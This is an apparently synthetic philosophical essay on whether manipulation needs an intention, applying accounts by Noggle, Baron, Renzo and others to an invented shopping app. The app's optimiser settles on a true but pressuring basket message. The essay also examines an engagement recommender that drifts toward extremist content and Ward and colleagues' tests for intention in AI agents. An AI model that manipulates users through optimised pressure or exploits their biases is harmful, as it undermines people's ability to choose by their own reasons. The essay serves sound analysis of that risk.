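# Manipulation Without a Manipulator's Intention: Intention, Function and Counterfactual Tests Applied to Persuasive Systems

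## What has to be decided when a system is said to manipulate

Manipulation is a form of influence, which covers anything that changes what someone believes, feels, wants or chooses. Philosophers usually explain manipulation by contrasting it with rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which threatens something the person cannot reasonably accept. Much influence is harmless. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a passenger who warns the driver (the "target", in the vocabulary of this debate) of an obstacle in the road.

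In the older literature, manipulators are people, such as Iago, the swindler and the friend who sulks. People now also complain of being manipulated by feeds, shopping interfaces, advertising systems and chatbots. These are designed products whose outputs change what people choose, and they can steer users in ways that no designer planned. When that happens, it is unclear whether "the app manipulated me" is literally true, a figure of speech, or a complaint about the company. The answer depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

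### Persuasion, coercion and the ground between

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, describes two clear cases of attempted influence without manipulation. Cody threatens to kill Valerie unless she gives him her money. Rick, a charity worker, asks Valerie for a donation and points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. In a third case, Jones wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will simply feel attracted to him. He makes no threat and gives no reasons, but many people would hesitate to call that manipulation, so "influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion" looks too broad to define manipulation.

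Other kinds of influence in the gap do seem manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan. He might then exaggerate the advantages of the option he prefers, make her feel guilty, nag her, lead her to doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he will sulk. Theories of what these tactics have in common fall roughly into three groups, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with cases that fit another. A teenager who openly nags for a new phone applies pressure but tricks nobody, while Iago's insinuations to Othello are trickery without pressure. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has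 no definition, and that tactics only resemble the clear cases to a greater or lesser degree.

Todd suggests two reasons why cologne seems innocent. People who go on dates know to expect such tactics, and Jones is not exploiting any special knowledge of his date's psychology. Todd extends the second reason to advertising: marketers typically work from general facts about people, which may be why much of what they do seems objectionable without quite amounting to manipulation. That defence is hard to apply to a system that records what each user responds to.

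Whether manipulation requires an intention is a separate question. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, treat it as preliminary because the answer will presumably be the same for coercion, so it cannot help to tell the two apart. Someone could decide that manipulation is trickery, pressure, or both, and still not know whether an unintended trick counts.

A further question is when manipulation is wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from the question of what manipulation is. In its altered version of Tonya's story, she has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who plays on her feelings to learn where it is. He manipulates her, but he seems justified. One common position is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. Another is that in some cases, such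 as a feint in sport, there is no reason against it.

The two questions overlap. Todd openly assumes that a good account of manipulation should exclude morally unproblematic influences, which is partly why cologne is a counterexample. Shlomo Cohen, whose recent book the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, drops this assumption and counts much harmless smoothing of social interactions as manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk report an argument from the philosopher Allen Wood for keeping the definition morally neutral. If someone asks what is wrong with social media, answering that it can be manipulative seems informative, but the answer would explain much less if manipulation were wrong by definition.

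Wood's neutral usage is safer for anyone judging a real product, because whether an app manipulates people does not settle whether the company must change it. An app might manipulate people into finishing a course of antibiotics, and one that does not manipulate them may still be selling them faulty heaters.

### A shopping app and its objective

In an invented example, a shopping app has room for one line of text above the payment button. When the space is empty, 60 of every 100 customers who reach that screen go on to pay. The company wants more of them to pay, so an engineer connects a text generator, which produces several hundred candidate lines, and software that tests them. A month later, most customers see the line "Four other people have this in their basket right now", and 66 in 100 pay. The line is true whenever it appears, but it is irrelevant because the warehouse holds two thousand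 of the item. No employee wrote the line, picked it or expected it to win.

The software has an optimisation objective, a measurable quantity that engineers set it to increase, which here is the share of checkouts that end in payment. It shows each candidate line to a small random group of customers and records only whether each one pays. It then shows the better-scoring lines more often, drops the worst, and repeats the process. The software contains no theory of why a line works, and nobody has to supply one. A line that correctly tells a customer she can return the lamp free of charge within thirty days gives her a reason to buy, and one that makes her afraid of losing the lamp to a stranger gives her little reason, but the two get the same score if they sell equally well.

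The pattern resembles one in the Stanford Encyclopedia, where an algorithm varies a platform's content, interface and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a more disturbing version. An engineer at Instagram wants to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows users of every kind extreme-right propaganda that urges insurrection, paired with gun advertisements. Some users like the videos and others find them repulsive but cannot look away, and both groups raise measured interest.

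The two examples go wrong at different points. The Instagram engineer wanted to serve people's existing interests but chose a metric that captured them poorly. The shopping app's metric matched what the company wanted, which was sales, and only the way it got them was surprising. A better metric might have solved the engineer's problem, but it would not answer an objection to the basket line unless it measured something about the customer besides whether she paid.

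A system could also pick up a manipulative turn of phrase by imitating human data, without being tuned towards a sales target. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a paper about manipulative behaviour without explicit human intent, points out that AI systems often learn this way.

### The act and the choice

"Manipulative" can describe what an influencer does or what happens to the target, and one can occur without the other. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulative action as an attempt, so it can fail. One of his cases is Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn the stones into bread. Christ refuses in the Gospel story, so Satan acts manipulatively but manipulates nobody. The conference draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* draws the same distinction from grammar, since "manipulative behavior" does not imply success but "Bob manipulated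 Jane" does. Todd describes the reverse case, in which neuroscientists steer a man through a chip in his brain. They are certainly manipulating him, but it sounds odd to say that they are "being manipulative", since they have no personal dealings with him.

In the shopping app, 66 of every 100 customers who see the basket line pay. If the line puts nobody off, 60 of them would have paid without it, so it changes six choices in every 100. The sales figures don't show which six customers were affected. If the line is manipulative, it is manipulative on all 100 screens, but a customer who says that it manipulated her in particular is making a further claim, which may be wrong.

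Even six may be too few. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Massimo Renzo the view that a manipulator can aim to have someone do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. On that view, a customer who always meant to buy the lamp, but now buys it in a mild panic, might also belong on the list.

An attempt also seems to need someone to make it, and it is hard to find anyone behind the app who is trying to hurry customers by mentioning other people's baskets. Writers on machines often ask instead what effect a message tends to have on the people who see it. This keeps the useful idea that a manipulative message can fail in a given case, without requiring anyone to have tried to manipulate.

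### Three counterfactual questions, and one about intention

Much of the disagreement about systems like this one comes from running together three questions, each of which asks what would have happened if something had been different:

1. Would the customer have chosen otherwise without the message?
2. Would she endorse her choice if she were informed and unhurried?
3. Would the app have shown her the message if it did not have this effect?

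The answers that point towards manipulation are yes, no and no, which is one reason why people lose track.

If the answer to the first question is yes, her choice depended on the message, in the sense that she would have chosen differently if the message had been absent. This simple dependence cannot be enough for manipulation, because good advice passes the same test. The driver would not have braked without the passenger's warning, and some customers would not have bought the lamp without learning about free returns.

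The second question concerns the customer's own judgment. Suppose two people buy the lamp because of the basket line, and both later learn about the two thousand lamps in the warehouse and have an evening to think it over. One is still glad she bought it, while the other feels foolish. The first question has the same answer for both of them, but the second does not. Dependence accounts of manipulation rely on both questions, but mainly the second. The main example is Tarsney (2024). *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* defines a statement as manipulative if it tends to move people away from what they would endorse with roughly this kind of information and time to think.

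The third question is why the message is on the screen, and the customer matters to it only as one of the many people whose behaviour kept the message there. It is easy to confuse with the first question because both are about causes. The first is whether the line caused her to buy the lamp, and the third is whether the line is there because people who see it buy. Either can be true without the other. If the law required the app to display a notice about a recycling fee, and the notice happened to raise sales a little, some customers would have chosen otherwise without it. But the notice would be on the screen whatever it did to sales, whereas the basket line's presence depends on its effect on sales.

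Function accounts rely on this third question. They hold that an influence is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have its effect, whether or not anyone intends that effect. The Cardiff University piece about the Instagram engineer takes this view, and adds that the effect must come from bypassing people's rational decision-making.

Intention accounts depend on what someone was actually aiming at, or what attitude they took towards the target. Noggle requires an attempt to lead the target astray, while Marcia Baron requires only the aim of getting one's way, pursued recklessly. An intention test can therefore give a different result from all three counterfactual questions. A manager might insist on a flashing "Hurry!" banner because she hopes to panic customers, yet they buy what they would have bought anyway and are content with it, and the banner stays up because she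 likes it. She has a manipulative intention, but none of the counterfactual questions gets an incriminating answer. The basket line is the opposite case, at least for the customer who feels foolish. All three questions get the incriminating answer, but no one at the company had any aim that involved that line. They did aim to sell lamps, and whether such a general aim is enough is disputed.

Intention and function are also easy to confuse because they occur together in ordinary life. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* uses the example of someone who shouts "Hold the door!". The shout is not accidental, and the speaker's aim of getting the door held explains it. A particular recommendation from a recommender system can be explained by what the system optimises for, with no such aim behind it.

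We can separate the two by asking what would happen if the effect disappeared. If the basket line stopped raising sales, the software would drop it within days. A manager who had chosen the same line because she believed in it would keep it as long as she still did, which could be years if she never looked at the sales figures.

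## Testing for intention when one person influences another

Suppose a human assistant in a shop, rather than the software, is selling the lamp. When a customer hesitates, she tells him that four other people have asked about it today. Her remark, like the app's line, is true but irrelevant, and he hurries to the till.

We can't tell from that description what she had in mind. She may have wanted to panic him. She may have believed that popular lamps are usually good and thought she was helping. Or she may have noticed that the remark sells lamps and never wondered why. Intention accounts treat these cases differently, and they differ on how much she must have had in mind to count as manipulating him.

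### From wanting a mistake to not caring about one

Massimo Renzo's test is the most demanding. In a 2025 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Renzo describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". The assistant would have to interfere with the customer's thinking in order to make him think badly. Chatting to him about football while he reads the label would also interfere, but it isn't manipulation if she is only passing the time. On this view, the customer keeps reasoning throughout. He reasons from "other people want this" to "I had better hurry", and her plan depends on his doing so. The encyclopedia objects to several accounts of this type that "a reason" can mean more than one thing. A customer who wrongly believes that this is the last lamp has a good reason to hurry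 given what he believes, but none given the facts.

Noggle's 1996 account also requires the influencer to intend that the other person fall short of an ideal, but she need not succeed, and the ideal is the one she herself holds. Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that bear on the matter at hand, so a true statement can be manipulative if it is meant to distract. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. B. F. Skinner's students supposedly broke that rule by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. In one example, Jill is worried about a lay-off at work, and her partner Jack reminds her of it while they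 are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that the anxiety will make her easier to bully. Jill's fear may be reasonable, but Jack wants it to influence a decision that it has nothing to do with.

Noggle uses the influencer's own standard partly because he doubts that there is an objective test of whether, say, anger or mere annoyance is called for. He gives two reasons for preferring the influencer's view to the target's. First, it parallels how we judge lying, since someone who asserts what he believes is false has lied even if the statement turns out to be true. Second, the influencer can always tell what she is attempting, and it makes little sense to forbid an act that people cannot tell they are performing.

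It follows that the same tactic can be manipulative or innocent. Describing starving children vividly is moral persuasion if you want a listener to feel as sad as you think their suffering warrants, but manipulation if you want him to feel guiltier than you think he should. It also follows that an assistant who sincerely considers popularity a good reason to buy a lamp manipulates nobody. Noggle accepts this about sincere advertisers, though he doubts there are any, and about a racist who stirs up fears that he himself thinks reasonable. Such a racist deserves condemnation for racism rather than for manipulation.

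Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, challenges this point with two harsher cases. A racist school principal talks down to a pupil to frighten and confuse her, because he sincerely believes that fear and submission are ideal for someone like her. Egon, an extreme narcissist, believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever suits him. However much he deceives people and plays on their emotions, he never leads them away from what he considers ideal, so on Noggle's account he never manipulates. A defender of Noggle could reply that Egon has beliefs only about what is convenient for him, not about what is ideal for other people. But Werner argues that drawing this distinction requires judging whether the influencer's beliefs are valid, and Noggle's account was simple because it avoided that judgment.

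The objection seems right, and it doesn't depend on people as strange as Egon. A lamp seller has an incentive to believe that everyone needs a lamp. If she comes to believe it, her sales patter changes from manipulation to advice, even though she says the same words.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum locate the intention in hiding the influence rather than in causing a mistake. Their 2019 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) adds that the hiding has to be intentional. On this test, the assistant can still be manipulating the customer even if she thinks the lamp is an excellent purchase, as long as she intends him not to notice how her remark is influencing him. If she said "I'm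 telling you this to hurry you up", she wouldn't be manipulating him.

Guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Werner reports that Susser and colleagues respond by classifying such open influence as either coercion or persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons. This response is consistent, but it excludes much of what people complain about when they say they were manipulated.

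Manipulation, in a formula that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Moti Gorin's work, is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". On Gorin's account, the manipulator need not hide the influence or intend the target to make a mistake, and the target's rationality can remain intact. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, builds on Gorin's work with the case of a politician who cares nothing for the environment but sees that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Noggle's account seems not to count her as a manipulator, because she never wanted the voters to make a mistake. Gorin's can, because she chose the arguments for their effect on votes and their soundness was a coincidence. Some people will feel that she is a hypocrite rather than a manipulator, so her case is weaker evidence than Iago's.

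Marcia Baron asks for least. The manipulator has to aim at getting the other person to do what she wants, and to show "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her 2014 paper. The paper's title borrows the term *mens rea* from criminal law, where recklessness roughly means going ahead despite a risk that one knows about. An assistant who wants the sale, and doesn't care whether her remark informs the customer or frightens him, fits the description. (Klenk's own account goes lower still, to indifference about whether the influence reveals reasons.)

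Baron's earlier work explains why she looks at attitude. It treats manipulativeness as a vice of steering other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is failing to steer someone who needs it, for instance by letting a drunk guest drive home. But excess alone doesn't make influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is overdoing it without manipulating anyone.

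### Pressure, and Noggle's later account

Manipulation by pressure is hard to explain on any account that requires the manipulator to want the target to have faulty beliefs or feelings. Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark wants her to eat, but he doesn't seem to want her beliefs or feelings to be faulty.

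Noggle's 1996 paper describes a milder case, in which Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. Hansel is trying to make Gretel misjudge how much his preference should count, but Mark may not be trying to make Carola misjudge anything. If his threat is credible, it gives her a real reason to eat, and she makes no error in acting on it.

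Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation*, offers a broader theory, the Mistake Account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty mental state, much as before. In pressure it is an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own judgment of what is best. The 1996 paper already used akrasia to explain why tempting someone is manipulative, and the book extends it to pressure in general. This probably does not cover Carola. She may judge, correctly, that a bad lunch is better than an injured husband, and in that case she acts on her own judgment. The encyclopedia leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

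The idea that manipulation makes its target go wrong has survived for thirty years, but the role of intention is less settled. In 1996, Noggle required that a manipulator intend to lead the target astray. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) says that, in the 2020 version of the theory, manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. Noggle's one-line summary of the 2025 version, in his encyclopedia entry, mentions the mistake but not the intention. In the entry's 2026 revision, he describes as "compelling" the reasons Baron and the philosopher Kate Manne give for thinking his 1996 requirement too strong.

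### What intention is supposed to exclude

The best argument for keeping some intention in the definition of manipulation is that the definition would otherwise include much ordinary behavior. People disturb each other's moods and attention all day, mostly by accident, and sometimes make poor decisions as a result.

In Graff's example, Alice has been scrolling through photos of her friends at parties one evening and growing increasingly insecure. Her friend Brandon messages to ask if she wants to join him at a concert. Alice is too anxious to think well about it, so her decision falls below any sensible ideal of rational choice. But few people would say that Brandon manipulated her. He didn't know what state she was in, so he can hardly have meant to use it.

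Now suppose that Brandon did know. He has noticed that Alice agrees to anything when she feels left out, and he waits until she has been scrolling for an hour. The message, the timing and the effect on Alice are the same as before, but this time he seems to be manipulating her, so the difference must lie in Brandon. An account based only on the quality of her decision cannot distinguish the two evenings.

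The scheming Brandon differs from the innocent one in what he knows as well as in what he is trying to do, so comparing them shows less about intention than it seems to. A third Brandon might know that Alice is feeling low but have always planned to ask her tonight, and send the message without further thought. He isn't trying to lead her astray, so he isn't manipulating her on Noggle's account. He might be on Baron's, because he wants her to come and goes ahead despite a risk he knows about.

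A function account also clears the innocent Brandon, without reference to intention. Graff observes that he would have sent the same message at the same moment even if it had not had this effect on her, so the effect does not explain why he sent it. Brandon's case is therefore strong evidence against defining manipulation purely by its effect on the target, but only moderate evidence for defining it by intention. Graff thinks that standard accounts do presuppose an intention or attitude, and argues that this makes them hard to apply to companies and algorithms.

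Even so, intention seems to matter morally in a way that the effect alone does not. People sometimes defend a nudge, meaning a deliberate but non-coercive push towards a better choice, by arguing that some push was unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so packed that passengers are bound to bump into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

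### Motives that people do not see in themselves

Anyone who holds that manipulation requires intention has to explain people who seem manipulative but don't mean to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Manne's example of Joan, who feels neglected by some of her relatives and gives them many lavish presents. In Manne's telling, it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan has no conscious aim of that kind. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even "despite consciously intending not to".

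A defender of intention can deny that Joan is manipulative, since she may just be a generous woman with touchy relatives. Or the defender can credit her with an intention that she doesn't recognise. Baron allows for such intentions, holding that a manipulator need not be aware of her aim. The conference draft *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* also allows for them, because it uses "manipulative" only for intentional behaviour but holds that intentional behaviour need not be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent".

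Whether this rescues the requirement depends on how we find out about the hidden motive. Suppose, to add to Manne's story, that Joan's presents get bigger when a relative stops phoning, that the niece who visits every week gets socks, and that Joan is cross for days when a nephew thanks her cheerfully for a gold watch and still doesn't come to lunch. Generosity alone would not easily explain these facts. But if she spent just as much on the niece, we would have to drop the idea of a hidden motive. Because the claim that Joan has an unconscious motive can fail a check like this, it adds something to the story, and it still separates her from an aunt whose presents cause guilt by accident.

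If our only evidence were that the relatives feel guilty, we would be inferring the intention from the effect. The intention requirement would then exclude nobody, since by the same reasoning Brandon would have an unconscious motive too.

There are drawbacks even in the good case. One of Noggle's two reasons for using the influencer's own standard was that an influencer can always tell what she is doing, but Joan can't. The parallel with lying is also weaker, since it is hard to make sense of a lie that the speaker doesn't know she is telling. And the best evidence about Joan, that her gifts grow as attention falls, is evidence about what keeps the behaviour going, so someone who rejected intention accounts altogether could use it just as well.

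Habitual manipulators are an easier case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, on patients with personality disorders whose manipulative behaviour is consistent and frequent and forms "an integral part of their interpersonal style". Habitual behaviour can still have an aim. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but can tell you why if you ask. Someone who has been guilt-tripping his family for thirty years may be similar. Klenk complains that Noggle's account doesn't settle whether the manipulator must be conscious of the aim at the time. Judging by the driver example, Noggle could safely say that the manipulator need not be.

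Small children are a harder case because they may lack the concepts that the intention requires. A four-year-old who sulks until she gets the window seat wants the seat, but to fit Noggle's account she must also be trying to make her father give her wishes more weight than she thinks they deserve. Noggle thought in 1996 that many sulking children sincerely believe their wishes matter more than other people's, which makes them selfish but not manipulative. The encyclopedia entry calls it counterintuitive for a theory to imply that children can't act manipulatively. The girl meets one of the conditions in Baron's account, since she plainly intends to get her way, but it is unclear whether a four-year-old can be reckless about the means. It may be better to count her as manipulative and be lenient about blame, which the encyclopedia treats as a separate matter.

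### Failed attempts and kind intentions

On Noggle's account, an attempt is enough for manipulation, so a shop assistant who tries to panic a customer has acted manipulatively even if the customer laughs and walks out.

The target's gratitude makes no difference either. Noggle (1996) describes two rivals for one person's affection at dinner together. One brings up a new finding in the other's field, knowing that he will talk about it at length and annoy the person they both want to impress. He may be delighted to hear the news, but bringing it up is still manipulative because the point was to distract him from what mattered that evening. Renzo defines manipulation as interference or influence that actually takes place, as do Susser and colleagues, so a failed attempt would count under their definitions only as attempted manipulation. This distinction matters little when judging the influencer,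 but a good deal when counting victims.

The accounts disagree more deeply about benevolent manipulation. In another version of the Irving and Tonya example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. By Noggle's 1996 standard, whether this counts as manipulation depends on the tactic. If Irving reminds her in painful detail of how the partner behaved, so that she is as frightened as he thinks she ought to be, he is moving her towards the ideal, and Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". If he invents a threat from the partner, he is leading her astray for her own good. Noggle counts that as manipulation but allows that it may be permissible, depending on how much is at stake and how far from the ideal Irving has to take her on the way.

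Renzo is stricter about the motive. He argues that even if Irving wants only what Tonya wants, he is imposing on her the end of getting what she wants, when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Anne Barnhill's definition is more lenient. It adds that the shortfall is typically, or likely, not in the target's self-interest, which makes it much harder to classify someone who acts kindly as a manipulator.

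*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* uses the film *Amélie* to argue that kindness does not excuse manipulation. Amélie secretly arranges other people's happiness, and at one point convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. The draft argues that a pleasant thing benefits you only if you are willing to have it, and to have it in that way, and nobody asked the widow whether she was. Intention accounts can reach the same verdict more simply, since Amélie deliberately gave her a false belief.

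Klenk's example of a well-meaning cafeteria manager is harder to judge. The manager puts healthy food where pupils will notice it so that they will eat more of it. Klenk argues that he doesn't aim at any fault in their thinking and at most accepts one as a side effect. But if the placement works only because pupils pay too much attention to whatever is in front of them, then that excess attention is his means, and people normally intend the means they choose. He might still not count as a manipulator on Noggle's account, under which the answer depends on whether he sincerely thinks the healthy food deserves the attention.

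Applying these accounts requires evidence of what the influencer was thinking, and the more demanding accounts require a lot of it. Noggle notes that when Smith makes Jones very angry, we have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and how he expects his own behaviour to affect that anger. Noggle concludes that it is better to encourage people to examine their own consciences than to set up a system of blame and punishment. He adds that we know these things best about friends and family, with whom punishment is usually out of place.

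A stranger's intentions are sometimes easier to detect. Suppose the customer asks the shop assistant whether the lamps are running out, and there are two thousand in the warehouse. If she tells him about those, she probably wasn't trying to panic him, but she probably was if she says she can't promise there will be any left tomorrow.

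## Deciding whose intention counts in a designed system

In *Persuasive Computers* (1998), the behaviour scientist B. J. Fogg assumes that machines have no intentions and concludes that a computer counts as persuasive technology only if those who create, distribute or adopt it mean to change someone's attitudes or behaviour. A step-counting watch qualifies if its manufacturer designed it to make people walk more, if an employer gives it to staff for that purpose, or if a man buys one to make himself walk more.

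This works well when designers choose every tactic. If a designer writes "Hurry!" above a payment button, her intention covers the word as well as the product. The shopping app is also persuasive technology on Fogg's definition, because the company meant it to raise sales. But that intention covers the line about free returns and the line about other people's baskets equally, and no person chose either of them. This isn't a mistake in Fogg's definition, since he was defining persuasion rather than manipulation, but anyone who wants to know whether the basket line manipulates has to find a more specific intention than selling lamps.

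*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds a similar gap in accounts that define manipulation as trickery. These accounts easily cover a fraudster who uses a text generator to write more scam letters, since he clearly means to trick people, but they have trouble with manipulation that emerges from a system without anyone intending it. Such manipulation may be the larger risk.

Graff looks for the missing intention in the company, its employees and the algorithm, and finds a problem with each.

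### The company

Whether a company can intend anything is controversial, though people talk as if it could. In *A Theory of Collective Virtue*, Baddorf and McKay (2024) give the example of blaming "Enron's greed" for investors' losses, but they add that attributing mental capacities to groups can sound absurd, as if a spirit hovered over the members. One way to avoid this is to treat a group's vice as the sum of its members' vices. Graff reports that most philosophical theories of collective intention similarly trace the group's intention back to individuals.

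The best reply comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. Suppose the lamp company runs a message only if it is both lawful and profitable, and three directors vote on the two points separately. The first thinks the message is lawful but unprofitable, the second thinks it is profitable but unlawful, and the third thinks it is both lawful and profitable. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company's policy is to run the message, even though two of the three directors would say no if asked whether to run it.

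This makes it more plausible that companies have intentions, but it doesn't give us an intention behind the basket line, because the directors never voted on it. We might instead credit the company with whatever intention best explains its conduct. Graff doubts that the evidence is good enough, since companies carefully control their decisions and especially their statements. What they reveal tends to be too general. The philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen argue that Google has a manipulative state of mind because it advised app developers to "consider multiple monetization models" in order to maximise revenue. Graff answers that Google didn't mention any type of influence in this advice.

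Lawyers are less troubled by this. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts infer intent, impute it and sometimes treat a fiction as fact in order to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state. That may be sensible for courts, but an intention that a judge imputes to reach a verdict can't help us find out whether the company had one.

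Inferring the company's intention from its conduct is more promising, provided we look at what the company does when it learns something. Suppose an analyst tells the sales director that customers who saw the basket line return twice as many lamps, and that many of them mention feeling rushed. If the director then orders the line for every page of the app, it is hard to deny that the company now means to sell by rushing people. The director might prefer not to hear the analyst. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, notes that some courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge of illegality as equivalent to intent, and that American agencies have used the idea against company officers who delegate to insulate themselves. But this applies only once there is something to know or avoid knowing. In the month when the software found the line and nobody looked, the company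 intended to sell lamps, and no one could have shown that it intended anything more specific.

### The people inside it

Graff objects to the second candidate because a company can do things that none of its staff intended. Sometimes an organisation as a whole could have foreseen a harm that no individual in it could have, and people can't intend what they can't foresee. Tarsney describes a political campaign that uses a language model to write and send individual text messages to voters. Some of the messages may be false or misleading without anyone on the campaign staff knowing.

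One reply is to look at the programmer's state of mind. Singapore's Court of Appeal did so in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case that Ashton discusses. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrency, and its programmer had set an extreme price for the program to use if it had no market data. Nine months later, a fault at the exchange, Quoine, left the program without that data, and trades went through at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that there had been a mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, in particular whether he knew that anyone accepting the price would be doing so by mistake. Quoine could not show that he did, and it lost the case.

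The court could look so far back because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had in effect already decided what it would do. The engineer at the lamp company chose a text generator and a target, and left the rest to the customers' behaviour, so her state of mind on the day she connected the software can't include an intention about the basket line. She may still have had an attitude towards lines of that kind. If she knew that such software often settles on messages that frighten people, and went ahead because she wanted the sales, that is close to Baron's recklessness. An email could prove it. An engineer to whom the thought never occurred would escape, although the customers would see the same line. (Graff's own solution is to stop looking for an intention and ask whether the company took a predictable risk with its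 users' autonomy, which is a form of negligence.)

### The algorithm

Graff thinks that people who want to push back against harmful influence should not rest their case on whether algorithms have mental states, because that question is so controversial. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid the controversy by defining intention without reference to a mind.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by the reasons for which an agent acts. In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which is inside. He intends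 to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

We can run the test on the shopping app in four steps:

1. Write down what earns the system its score. Here it is one point for each customer who pays.
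2. Choose an alternative policy, such as leaving the space above the button empty. The basket line scores 66 points per 100 customers and the empty space scores 60.
3. Guarantee the outcome. Imagine that with the space empty, each customer still does whatever she would have done on seeing the line. The empty space now scores 66 as well.
4. Compare the two. The empty space has become as good as the basket line, so the payments were the reason for showing the line, and the app counts as intending them.

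The full definition adds that we must guarantee the outcome in as few circumstances as possible. Sixty of the customers pay whatever the screen shows, so there is no need to guarantee anything about them. Guaranteeing the other six payments is enough. Ward and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}]$$

where $\pi$ is the actual policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the alternative and $U$ is the score. The long subscript means that in the circumstances $W$, the outcomes $Y$ take the values they would have had under $\pi$. With the six customers as $W$, the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 0.60 + 0.06. The app therefore intends to cause six payments in every 100 screens, the same six that the sales figures cannot identify. In a similar example from the paper, a video recommender earns its score by keeping a user watching, and the user sometimes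 falls asleep with the app running. The recommender gets its score on those nights too, but it doesn't intend to, because he would have "watched" whatever it showed.

Nobody doubted that the software's goal was payment, but a complaint of manipulation is about the panic. Ward and colleagues count the necessary means to an intended outcome as intended too, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. To apply their test to the panic, we suppose that the panic, rather than the payment, is guaranteed whatever the screen shows. If the basket line sells lamps by making people panic, an empty screen would then sell just as many, so the panic is an intended means. If the line merely alarms a customer who was going to pay anyway, her alarm is a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car.

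But under this definition, an outcome can count as intended only if it appears in the agent's own model of the world. The software keeps no record of panic, so panic can't count. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, which drops the agent's model and tests whether the system changes its behaviour when someone holds the outcome fixed in the real world. The lamp company could put a countdown clock on every page, so that all customers feel the same panic, and let the software repeat its trials. If the software then dropped the basket line, the behavioural version would count panic as intended.

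The two versions provably agree for an agent that finds the best policy under every change to its surroundings and changes policy only when it gains from the change. The shopping software falls well short. It adapts slowly, by trial and error, and if the engineer turns off the trials and leaves the winning line in place, it won't adapt at all. So the answer about panic depends on which version we use and on whether "the system" includes the trials. It seems right to include them, since they put the line on the screen.

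Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on existing systems. One was an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers placed it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its behaviour and passed.

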